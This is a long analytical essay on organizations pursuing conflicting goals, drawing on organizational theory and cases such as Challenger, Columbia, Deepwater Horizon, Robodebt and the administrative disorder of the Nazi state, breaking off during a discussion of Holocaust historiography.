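In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that a business has no single goal, because it is a coalition of people who want different things. Sales staff want quick deliveries, production managers want long, uninterrupted runs, and accountants want little money tied up in stock. Each department works toward its own goal and settles for results that are good enough.

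Cyert and March thought managers rarely decide which of these goals matters most, and instead deal with whichever one is causing trouble. When customers complain about late orders, managers interrupt production runs to fill them. Costs then rise, so the next quarter the managers insist on long runs, and orders fall behind again. Each decision is a reasonable response to the latest problem, but over a year the decisions keep undoing each other.

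Firms can tolerate conflicting aims partly because they have slack, meaning more money, staff or time than they need. A company with a full warehouse can deliver quickly without interrupting production, so its sales and production managers have little to argue about. If it sells the warehouse to save money, the managers start arguing again, even though their goals haven't changed.

Pursuing conflicting goals in turn can also be a sensible way to cope. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* used computer simulations of organizations with many performance targets. When the targets were only weakly related, the organizations tended to get stuck because hardly any change improved every target at once. Working on different goals at different times helped them start improving again.

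Other research is more favorable to pursuing multiple goals at once. According to the McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, firms that pursue efficiency and quality at the same time may discover changes that improve both. Firms whose staff often coordinate face to face cope better with the added difficulty of pursuing both than firms that rely on information technology.

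### Paying for what is easy to count

Managers can also create conflicting aims by accident when they decide what to reward. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), Steven Kerr gave the example of universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. He also argued that American soldiers had more reason to avoid danger and less reason to win in Vietnam than in the Second World War. Most soldiers in the Second World War could go home only once it was won, while those in Vietnam went home at the end of a fixed tour, whatever happened in the war.

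In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewarding one task can discourage work on another. Suppose a mechanic on a flat wage spends 30 hours a week on repairs and 10 on safety inspections. She doesn't mind which she does, so she follows her manager's instructions. The manager can count repairs but can't tell how carefully she inspects, and he introduces a bonus of $5 per repair. If she can finish two repairs an hour, each hour of inspection now costs her $10 in lost bonuses, or $100 a week for the full 10 hours. A larger bonus would increase that cost.

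Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage, even when part of the work is easy to measure. The employer can also separate the jobs. A garage could pay one person a bonus for repairs and another a flat wage for inspections. But the mechanic would then want to finish cars quickly while the inspector would have no reason to hurry, which is the kind of disagreement between departments that Cyert and March described.

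### Conflicting duties by law

Managers of a private company can usually drop a product that interferes with a more important one, but the head of a public agency often can't drop a conflicting goal. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson emphasized that legislators and other outsiders set a public agency's goals and control much of its money and staffing. They also expect it to meet many other demands, such as fair hiring and public consultation. An agency's goals can conflict because a law needs votes from people who want different things, and one way to get those votes is to promise something to each of them.

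The law can require an agency to pursue aims that are hard to reconcile. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) explains that American law requires the Forest Service to manage its land for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife and fish. The National Park Service has to leave the parks unimpaired and provide for people to enjoy them. These aims conflict in the Yosemite Valley, where millions of visitors a year want to drive and their cars pollute the air. The Food and Drug Administration has to review new drugs promptly but also make sure they are safe, which takes time.

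Biber argues that agencies tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even when an agency's staff are working hard and no industry has captured it. His main example is the Forest Service, which critics have accused of favoring timber over environmental protection. Officials can count the timber that leaves a forest much more easily than they can measure the health of what remains.

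An agency with conflicting legal duties may still behave quite consistently if its staff favor the same goal year after year. An outsider could then predict its behavior better from what the staff measure than from the agency's official duties.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. Congress could make the difficult decisions itself, but it has limited time. It could divide the duties between agencies, but this is hard when the duties concern the same land, as with timber and wildlife in one forest. It can also let one agency check another. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service reviews other agencies' plans to make sure they don't drive a species to extinction. Private citizens can sue to enforce the result, which makes this check stronger but also leads to expensive litigation.

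*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* examines agencies that must both support and restrain the same people or businesses. Their staff were less certain than staff at other agencies about how their work contributed to the agency's goals, and the agencies were less likely to achieve those goals. Some of the difference could arise because legislators give conflicting duties to agencies whose work is already difficult.

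### The garbage-can model

All these explanations assume that people in an organization are trying to achieve some goal. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) dropped that assumption in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They described "organized anarchies", where preferences are vague or inconsistent, nobody fully understands how the work gets done, and the people taking part in decisions come and go. Universities were their main example, but they thought almost every organization is like this some of the time.

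In their theory, four things flow through an organization more or less independently:

- problems, which may be anything from a budget shortfall to a personal grudge
- solutions, which people may be promoting before anyone has a use for them, such as a new computer system
- participants, who have other demands on their time
- occasions for choice, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill

In the garbage can model of organizational choice, each occasion for making a decision is a can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The outcome depends heavily on which of these happen to arrive together.

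Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with 10 participants, 10 choices and 20 problems, running for 20 periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. The participants together have 5.5 units of effort per period, which the program multiplies by 0.6 to represent imperfect solutions, leaving 3.3. Each problem needs 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units of effort, depending on the load the researchers set. In every period, each participant and each problem goes to whichever available choice is closest to a decision. Participants make a choice once they have put in enough effort to deal with all the problems attached to it.

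Suppose a university department is choosing a new professor, and two old disputes, about office space and teaching loads, become attached to the decision. Each dispute adds 2.2 units to the effort needed, for a total of 4.4. All ten participants work on the choice for one period, but together they contribute only 3.3 units. Then a choice about the curriculum opens. It has no problems attached yet, so it is closer to a decision, and both disputes move there. The department can now appoint a professor, but nobody has settled either dispute.

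Cohen and colleagues described three ways that organizations make decisions. In "flight", the organization decides after the problems attached to a choice have moved to another choice, so the decision doesn't solve them. In "oversight", it decides quickly, before any problem becomes attached to the choice. Only in "resolution" does the organization solve problems, by working on them until it reaches a decision.

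They ran 324 versions of the simulation, varying the load, the timing of arrivals, how effort was divided, and which people and problems could reach each choice. On average, only 1 of the 10 choices was still unmade at the end, but 12.3 of the 20 problems were unsolved. Only 40% of choices solved a problem. A shortage of effort doesn't fully explain these results. Under the lightest load, solving every problem would have taken 22 of the 66 available units of effort, yet 45% of choices were still made by flight or oversight.

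Important choices were particularly unlikely to solve problems. In versions with a hierarchy, 86% of important early choices were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of unimportant early ones. One type of organization made nearly all its decisions, so it would have looked very efficient by that measure, but it solved almost no problems.

### Does the simulation match the theory?

The garbage can model became one of the best known in organizational research, but no detailed critique of it appeared for nearly thirty years. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the program and found that the participants and problems moved in lockstep. They concluded that the simulation was incompatible with the theory it was meant to represent, and that the theory was too unclear to support scientific progress.

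Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain the main objections. The theory describes people, problems and solutions meeting largely by chance, but in the program the participants and problems all follow the same rule, so they move together from one choice to the next. In the university example, the ten participants would leave for the curriculum meeting along with the problems, and the appointment would go through with nobody present. The program also has no separate solutions, only the fixed multiplier of 0.6.

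Johan Olsen, one of the three original researchers, replied that they had built the program this way to convey how people in organizations keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi were not satisfied, because a simulation can't provide evidence for a result its programmers put in deliberately. The sociologist John Padgett accepted that the herding drove several of the original results but thought it was not essential to the theory (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020, *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*).

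Another response was that the critics couldn't accept what the theory described. Healy (2010), in *Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review*, quotes a scholar who cites the attack as an example of a wider disagreement about rules that organizations adopt but never enforce. Some theorists assume that powerful people want such rules enforced, so if the rules go unenforced for long, someone must be cheating or not paying attention. Others think it is normal for such rules to go unenforced. This disagreement may explain why the argument became so heated, but it doesn't fix the program.

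Fioretti and Lomi tried to repair the original model by building a new simulation in which participants, problems, solutions and choices all move at random. It reproduced five of the eight original results, including the most important one, that most decisions solve no problems. About 63% of participants' encounters with problems were with problems they had already met, compared with 13% of their encounters with choices.

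This test is better but not very demanding. Fioretti and Lomi point out that a decision by oversight requires a participant, a choice and a solution to meet, while a decision by resolution also requires a problem. Three things meet by chance more often than four, so the main result follows almost directly from random movement, whereas real meetings usually have an agenda.

Experiments with people give the original program some support. In *Garbage Can in the Lab* (2012), most people's behavior fitted the model. Glynn and colleagues report that people moved to the choice closest to a decision 57% of the time, but to the one furthest from a decision 34% of the time. Moving at random solved more problems than the original rule or the participants did. In a study of open-source software, bugs that already had many programmers working on them attracted still more, which suggests that some herding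 is realistic.

Bendor later built garbage-can models with one of his fellow critics. In *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, Bendor and Shotts (2012) found that behavior could be chaotic in the short run but still follow predictable patterns, which depended on how much people's preferences conflicted, what they paid attention to and how often they made mistakes.

Glynn and colleagues treated problems as a queue, like callers waiting on a telephone line. If staff drop problems that have waited too long, the queue moves faster but fewer problems get solved. An operator who earns a bonus for the number of calls handled has a reason to cut off a difficult caller and pretend it was an accident. The bonus is enough to cause this without a chance meeting. The garbage-can model is a plausible description of how decisions can go wrong, but most of the evidence for it still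 comes from simulations, so nobody knows how common such decisions are.

### Do organizations have goals at all?

In Understanding Society's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, the philosopher Daniel Little argues that organizations lack the unity of a single actor. An individual collects information, considers the options and acts, whereas an organization divides these tasks among different people. In an international crisis, for example, a government collects separate assessments from intelligence, military and trade specialists, who have different methods and interests. Its leaders then depend on other people to carry out their decisions, and those people may have aims of their own. A government can therefore adopt two policies that undercut each other, which a sensible person would try to avoid. Its goals can also change quickly when outside groups gain or lose influence.

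Little compares this to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can guarantee consistent group choices while meeting certain reasonable conditions. He suggests that no organizational design can guarantee a high degree of consistency either. The analogy doesn't prove this, or show how inconsistent a well-run organization has to be. Little acknowledges that individuals have weak wills too, but thinks organizations are much worse at carrying out plans. The difference is less sharp than it seems, since people can fail to save for retirement for decades while sincerely planning to.

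An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further and argues that bureaucracies and markets have nothing that could reasonably count as intentions, although people have long talked as if they did.

The opposing view is that many organizations pursue profit or survival steadily, even when their departments disagree. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can produce this result even if managers don't know how to maximize profit. Firms that keep losing money eventually close, so the survivors tend to be those that behaved profitably, by skill or by luck. This pressure is strong for a small restaurant but much weaker for a company with large cash reserves, and it may barely affect a government agency.

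An organization's survival can come to matter more than its founding purpose. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. After an effective vaccine arrived in 1955, the charity changed its official aim to fighting birth defects and kept raising money instead of closing.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we ask which inconsistencies someone has the power and motive to correct. Little suggests in another post, *Organizational dysfunction*, that an organization corrects a fault when influential people can see it, trace its cause and would benefit from fixing it. Shareholders will press a company to fix a fault that seriously reduces its profits. Soviet officials could see that collective farms were failing, but the public had no way to make them act. Little thinks nuclear regulation in the United States has a similar weakness, because the public's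 interest in safety is spread thinly while the industry's interests are concentrated.

A company can therefore be fairly coherent about profit and incoherent about almost everything else. If its sales and production departments keep undoing each other's work, the lost money will show up in the accounts, and someone will probably intervene. But if their conflict also pollutes a river and nobody charges the company for the damage, its managers will have no financial reason to prevent that damage.

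## What harm do organizations with conflicting aims do, and why does it recur?

Organizations sometimes repeat mistakes even after serious losses. NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, each to a fault its engineers had known about for years. Like the other organizations in this section, it had to balance safety or legality against speed, readiness or money.

### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings did not seal it properly in the cold. Engineers had seen gas erode O-rings on earlier flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers questioned their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

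Original documents in the National Archives showed that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought so too. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the presidential commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules. For example, managers had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching, and these waivers, which sounded like misconduct, were a formal step in NASA's procedures.

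Vaughan found what she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs once considered unacceptable. In *System Effects*, she explains that something unexpected happened on every shuttle flight, so one more anomaly did not alarm engineers. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with worse damage, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded the range they had accepted, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually damage was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

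Each safe return made the next launch easier to justify, but safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the seals had had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. The temperature records were more informative. The seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The presidential commission found that nobody had analyzed the flight history carefully enough to use it on the eve of the launch.

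On Vaughan's account, NASA's conflicting aims affected what it counted as a good enough reason to delay a flight, but it did not knowingly trade safety for schedule. It always stopped flying to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it needed to meet deadlines to secure funding from Congress, and it would not stop for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. This doesn't entirely excuse the managers, because following a bad rule about when to delay can be negligent, and the Thiokol engineers had warned them of the danger.

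### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, according to Vaughan, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam about the same size and said, "We were comfortable with it."

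The official inquiry found that many of the conditions behind the Challenger disaster had returned. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the inquiry's conclusion that NASA again had too little concern about unexpected behavior, a "silent safety program" and schedule pressure.

After 1986, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, recorded every anomaly, and let engineers and astronauts take part in the final review before each launch. The presidential commission had also told it to create a safety office with its own money and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each space center still reported to the center's director and depended on money from the activities they were checking.

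Other improvements did not last. The International Space Station brought new deadlines. Budgets rose after the accident and then fell, so NASA cut safety staff and gave more of their work to contractors. The shuttle also flew safely 87 times between the two accidents, which revived the belief that it was a routine vehicle.

NASA officials rejected the comparison with Challenger. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*, they argued that since that accident even junior employees had been able to raise concerns that could stop a launch. But this was little help once Columbia was in orbit, when engineers asked for pictures of the wing and managers didn't pursue the requests.

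Vaughan worked on the inquiry's staff, and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the inquiry is not an independent test of her theory. Its judgment that the accidents had the same causes depends partly on her theory, though the facts about money and staffing don't. Vaughan also acknowledges that, in hindsight, people tend to overlook any mistakes the earlier reforms prevented.

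In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its recommendations. One difficulty was that NASA tried to change its culture to a deadline. It invited bids for the work on December 16, 2003, with a due date of January 6 that it later extended by ten days. It expected evidence of change within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Vaughan saw this schedule as the same production pressure the Board had criticized.

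The shuttle then flew 22 more times without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011. This is only weak evidence that it had become safer, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Nuclear weapons and the reliability debate

The armed forces want nuclear weapons to work immediately when a president orders it, and never at any other time. Keeping armed bombers in the air makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all in a surprise attack, but also makes a crash with bombs on board more likely.

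In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to compare two theories of accidents. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed in 1984, holds that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

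High reliability theory comes from researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They argued that an organization can run dangerous operations safely if its leaders put safety first, duplicate important equipment and checks, train staff strictly and learn from mistakes. Nuclear forces should be a favorable case for this theory, since they have disciplined staff, generous budgets and strong reasons to be careful.

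Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. An officer had to drive toward the planes to stop them.

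In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule, Greenland. The ordinary explosives in the bombs scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The plane had been circling near the base's missile-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, its crew could report whether the base had been attacked or just had a technical fault. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, this precaution against false alarms could have caused one, because the radar and the plane would have gone silent together, much as they would in a Soviet attack.

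No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so supporters of high reliability theory can argue that the safeguards worked. Sagan replies that luck and individual common sense played too large a part. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) similarly argues that some risks are endemic to hazardous technologies, from spaceflight and deep-water drilling to the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Both theories are hard to disprove. If there has been no accident, a follower of Perrow can say it hasn't happened yet. If a well-run organization has an accident, its admirers can decide it wasn't really a high-reliability organization. Daniel Little asks in *High reliability organizations* (2019) whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

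In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that lessons from organizations admired for their reliability apply to complex, high-risk systems, partly because some of those organizations can slow down. An aircraft carrier can send a plane around again if its landing looks unsafe, but the space shuttle had only one attempt at landing.

Still, some organizations facing severe risks have done well for decades. The Columbia inquiry examined three of them, including the US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, when the program began, and has since lost none that the program had certified. The people who certify a submarine are separate from those who have to deliver it on time.

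### The Minerals Management Service

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that enforced the safety rules, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. The national commission that investigated the disaster blamed this combination of duties. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". More drilling raised revenue, and strict enforcement could slow drilling down.

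Carrigan thinks this explanation is too simple in *Reform in Real Time*. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 because earlier agencies had failed to collect what oil companies owed. Its revenue staff worked in Colorado, while its leasing and safety staff were mostly in Louisiana, and the two offices had trouble sharing even production data. Critics mostly complained that MMS collected too little money. Before the spill, members of Congress introduced several bills to reorganize it, but none would have split it up.

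Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation. In the next 14 years they testified at only one, which was mainly about drilling on land. Presidents of both parties supported more offshore drilling, and by early 2010 so did much of the public. The safety record was also reassuring. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, when a single well released 40 times as much in three months.

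These facts make it unlikely that revenue officials were influencing safety inspectors. They are weaker evidence against influence by leasing staff, who worked closely with safety staff in the same division. Congress's lack of interest in the conflict between leasing and safety doesn't show that it was harmless.

The Interior Department dissolved MMS a month after the explosion and gradually divided its work among three bodies responsible for revenue, leasing and safety. The safety body, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), opened in October 2011. According to Carrigan, daily work hardly changed. The revenue staff had already been separate. The leasing and safety bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans building and shared a computer system, and a task force listed 49 ways they still depended on each other.

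*Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found slow progress. BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for deciding when to warn a company and when to fine it. In 2011 BSEE had arranged for its environmental staff to report to headquarters, so that regional managers could not neglect the staff's concerns. It reversed the change in 2015 without a clear explanation.

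BSEE issued new procedures in 2017 and 2018, and GAO later closed all nine of the recommendations in its audit as implemented. In 2021, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council, GAO took the reorganization off its list of high-risk programs. But enforcement was still weak in places. The Oil & Gas Journal (2024) reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf had missed their deadlines for plugging or removal, over 75% of the equipment that was idle or on expired leases.

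None of these audits can show what the split achieved on its own, because the government also introduced stricter rules for well design and testing and required companies to have safety management plans. Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico* describes a National Academies report that found considerable improvement in how most of the industry managed risk, but the new rules or the companies' own fear of another disaster could explain that.

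The government has since undone part of the split. The interior secretary signed an order in July 2026 combining the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, as Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. In *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the Interior Department promised better coordination with no loss of safety standards. Four Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to examine the merger in a letter on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026). They feared the loss of a "firewall" between development and safety while the department was also losing staff. Carrigan's research suggests the merger could change less than either side expects, although the bureaus may have grown further apart in nearly 15 years of separation.

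### Robodebt

In the American cases, most of the people involved thought the risk was acceptable. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, several parts of the government received warnings that what they were doing was illegal.

From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, wanted to save money, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind them. Entitlement depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year, so the system divided the year's income by 26.

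Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system spreads her income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 every two weeks, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If she can't find old payslips to disprove this, she receives a demand for money she doesn't owe.

In July 2023, a royal commission found that lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would be unlawful, and that the proposal sent to the Cabinet left out this advice. It also found that officials misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, when it looked into the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether the scheme was legal.

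Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against the use of averages in several cases that year. The government did not appeal, so each ruling canceled one person's debt and the scheme kept running. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and most other recipients never heard of the rulings. In 2018 a private law firm drafted advice that the scheme was unlawful, and Social Services left it as a draft.

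The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that doing so had no legal basis and shortly before the government conceded a test case. By then, according to a Federal Court judge, it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The scheme also cost the government more than it saved.

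Robodebt was partly misconduct, since the commission found that some officials had behaved dishonestly. But dividing the work between two departments made it easier for the misconduct to continue. Human Services could assume Social Services had dealt with the law, and Social Services could treat the scheme as Human Services' project.

Holding people to account has been slow. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

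### Do conflicting aims usually lead to harm?

Disasters are a biased sample, because official inquiries rarely examine agencies with conflicting aims that performed well. Nearly every large organization has such aims, so finding them in one that had a disaster doesn't show that they caused it.

Airlines have to balance safety against profit. In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve examined how airlines changed their fleets when they fell short on either goal. They concluded that the goal that seems most important to an airline's survival tends to take priority. This may help explain why flying is so safe even though airlines compete fiercely on price, since a crash can drive customers away. An illegal debt notice sent to a poor person doesn't threaten a government department's survival in this way. The study didn't measure how many people get hurt, though.

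The evidence on government agencies is less favorable. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey (2005) measured how unclear US federal agencies' goals were, partly by how much each agency relied on subjective measures of its success. Employees of agencies with less clear goals generally rated their agency's productivity and quality of work lower. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, the strain of both supporting and restraining the same people largely explained why agencies with more programs performed worse.

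These are average differences in performance, and poor performance often means slow service rather than serious harm. Separating the aims isn't always better. In *Structured to Fail* (2017), Carrigan argues that regulators sometimes do better with competing duties than without them. If one agency issues leases and another enforces safety, somebody still has to settle their disagreements, and the two may not share what they know.

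### Why are these organizations hard to correct?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In Robodebt, one person designed the calculation, another wrote the Cabinet paper, another answered the Ombudsman and thousands more dealt with the public, so each could point to somebody else's part.

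Thompson thought officials should answer for what they personally contributed, including harm they could have prevented. He rejected both the idea that responsibility belongs only to the person at the top and the idea that everyone shares it equally. Holding individuals responsible matters for deterrence, because the threat of punishment has little effect on people who expect the blame to fall on someone else or on nobody.

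Vaughan is more doubtful that punishing individuals helps. NASA replaced the managers it held responsible for Challenger, and their successors made similar decisions about foam. She argues that newcomers may be alarmed by an accepted fault at first, but often go along with it once they learn why others accept it. The two views are compatible, because holding officials personally responsible may discourage them from hiding legal advice but does little to stop them from taking a risk that everyone honestly considers acceptable.

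A reform can also exist mainly on paper. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many official structures and policies because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from the real work so that it can continue undisturbed. NASA's central safety office fits this description, since it existed on the organization chart but lacked the authority the commission had called for. BSEE also fits to some extent, because it was a new body but still used its predecessor's procedures in 2016.

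Outsiders usually see the official structure first, so they may believe a problem is solved when little has changed. But a reform that exists only on paper can be put into practice later. The Government Accountability Office kept reviewing the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, and within a few years the bureau had the written procedures it had lacked.

### Overlap and opposition as safeguards

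Some conflict and duplication may also be worth keeping. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that reformers were wrong to treat all overlap between government bodies as waste. A car with two separate braking systems can still stop when one fails, and Landau thought government worked in a similar way. He saw the American constitution's two legislative chambers and separate courts as deliberate duplication.

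Suppose each of three reviewers misses one dangerous error in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 cases. But if they all rely on the same faulty analysis, the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed, and one error in five gets through.

NASA's reviews were closer to the second situation. Four levels of officials examined each launch, and critics could speak openly, but the higher levels depended on the project engineers' analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the organization's structure kept people from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody was hiding it. An independent outside safety panel inspected only occasionally and tended to hear about a problem only if engineers had already labeled it serious. In Australia, the Ombudsman relied partly on information from the departments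 it was investigating.

Sagan raised two further problems with redundancy. Backups can cause accidents, as the bomber near Thule nearly did. People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check their work. If each of the three reviewers misses half the errors instead of a fifth because two colleagues will also check, one error in eight will get past all three, even if they work independently.

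Opposition works better when the opponent can collect evidence and stop the project. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, considered the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more, despite the company's repeated pressure. While she waited, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. The agency's conflicting duties of speed and safety protected people in this case.

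Carney also recognized the problem with Robodebt, but he could only cancel the debts in the cases before him. When reviewers can detect an error but can't stop the whole process, most of the harm may continue.

People who can block a harmful project can also block changes meant to fix the organization. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical decisions and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Many people at NASA objected, partly because the proposal did not fit their ideas about who should be accountable.

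## Can a disorganized state commit harm on the scale of a plan?

Nazi Germany is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that disorder limits harm. Its government was more disorderly than NASA, the Minerals Management Service or the Australian welfare departments, and unlike them, it set out to hurt people. Between 1941 and 1945, the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Historians have argued for decades about how such a disorderly government came to do this.

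### A government without a cabinet

In *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), the historian Ian Kershaw calls "systemlessness" the hallmark of Hitler's regime. By early 1938 the ministers had stopped meeting as a cabinet. Hitler disliked reading documents, and the few orders he gave about domestic government tended to be vague and spoken. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, the official who linked Hitler to the ministries, had to beg an adjutant for an appointment after nearly seven weeks without being able to report in detail.

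Hitler also kept giving special tasks to commissioners who answered only to him, and Nazi Party offices competed with state offices at every level. He authorized the killing of disabled patients in a few lines signed on his private notepaper, and refused to issue a law or decree. Officials and doctors acting on that note had killed more than 70,000 people by mid-1941.

The rival offices also wanted different things from anti-Jewish policy in 1938, as the German historian Hans Mommsen explained in Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg's *An Interview With Prof. Hans Mommsen* (1997). Local party leaders wanted to fund their branches with Jewish property. Hermann Göring, who ran the economic preparations for war, wanted foreign currency to buy raw materials. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and his subordinate Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, wanted to make Jews emigrate. These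 aims conflicted because other countries were less willing to admit people the German state had robbed.

The disorder harmed the regime. According to The Independent's review of Kershaw's biography of Hitler, while the eastern front was collapsing, ministers spent months arguing about matters such as whether to suspend horse racing.

### Intention or improvisation?

At a 1979 conference, the historian Tim Mason named the two sides of the debate. "Intentionalists" explained the Nazi regime's actions by Hitler's aims, while "functionalists" explained them by how its institutions worked.

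Browning's *The Development of Holocaust Research* (2026) summarizes the main positions. Among the intentionalists, Eberhard Jäckel argued that Hitler formed a "blueprint" in the 1920s for conquering territory in the east and destroying the Jews. Lucy Dawidowicz thought Hitler had conceived of killing the Jews as early as 1918 or 1919 and then waited for opportunities.

Hitler's statements give this view some support. In a 1919 letter he named the removal of the Jews altogether as the final goal, and in January 1939 he told the German parliament that another world war would bring the "destruction of the Jewish race in Europe". But "removal" could mean several things, and until 1941 the regime mainly tried to drive Jews out. Mommsen pointed out that Hitler also meant the 1939 speech to press Western governments to pay for Jewish emigration, and that he had said something almost identical in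 1932.

In the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France, German officials planned to ship Europe's Jews to Madagascar. They dropped the plan when Germany failed to defeat Britain, whose navy controlled the sea routes. Browning (2023), in *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution*, observes that if they had carried it out, historians would now cite Madagascar as proof of what Hitler had always intended.

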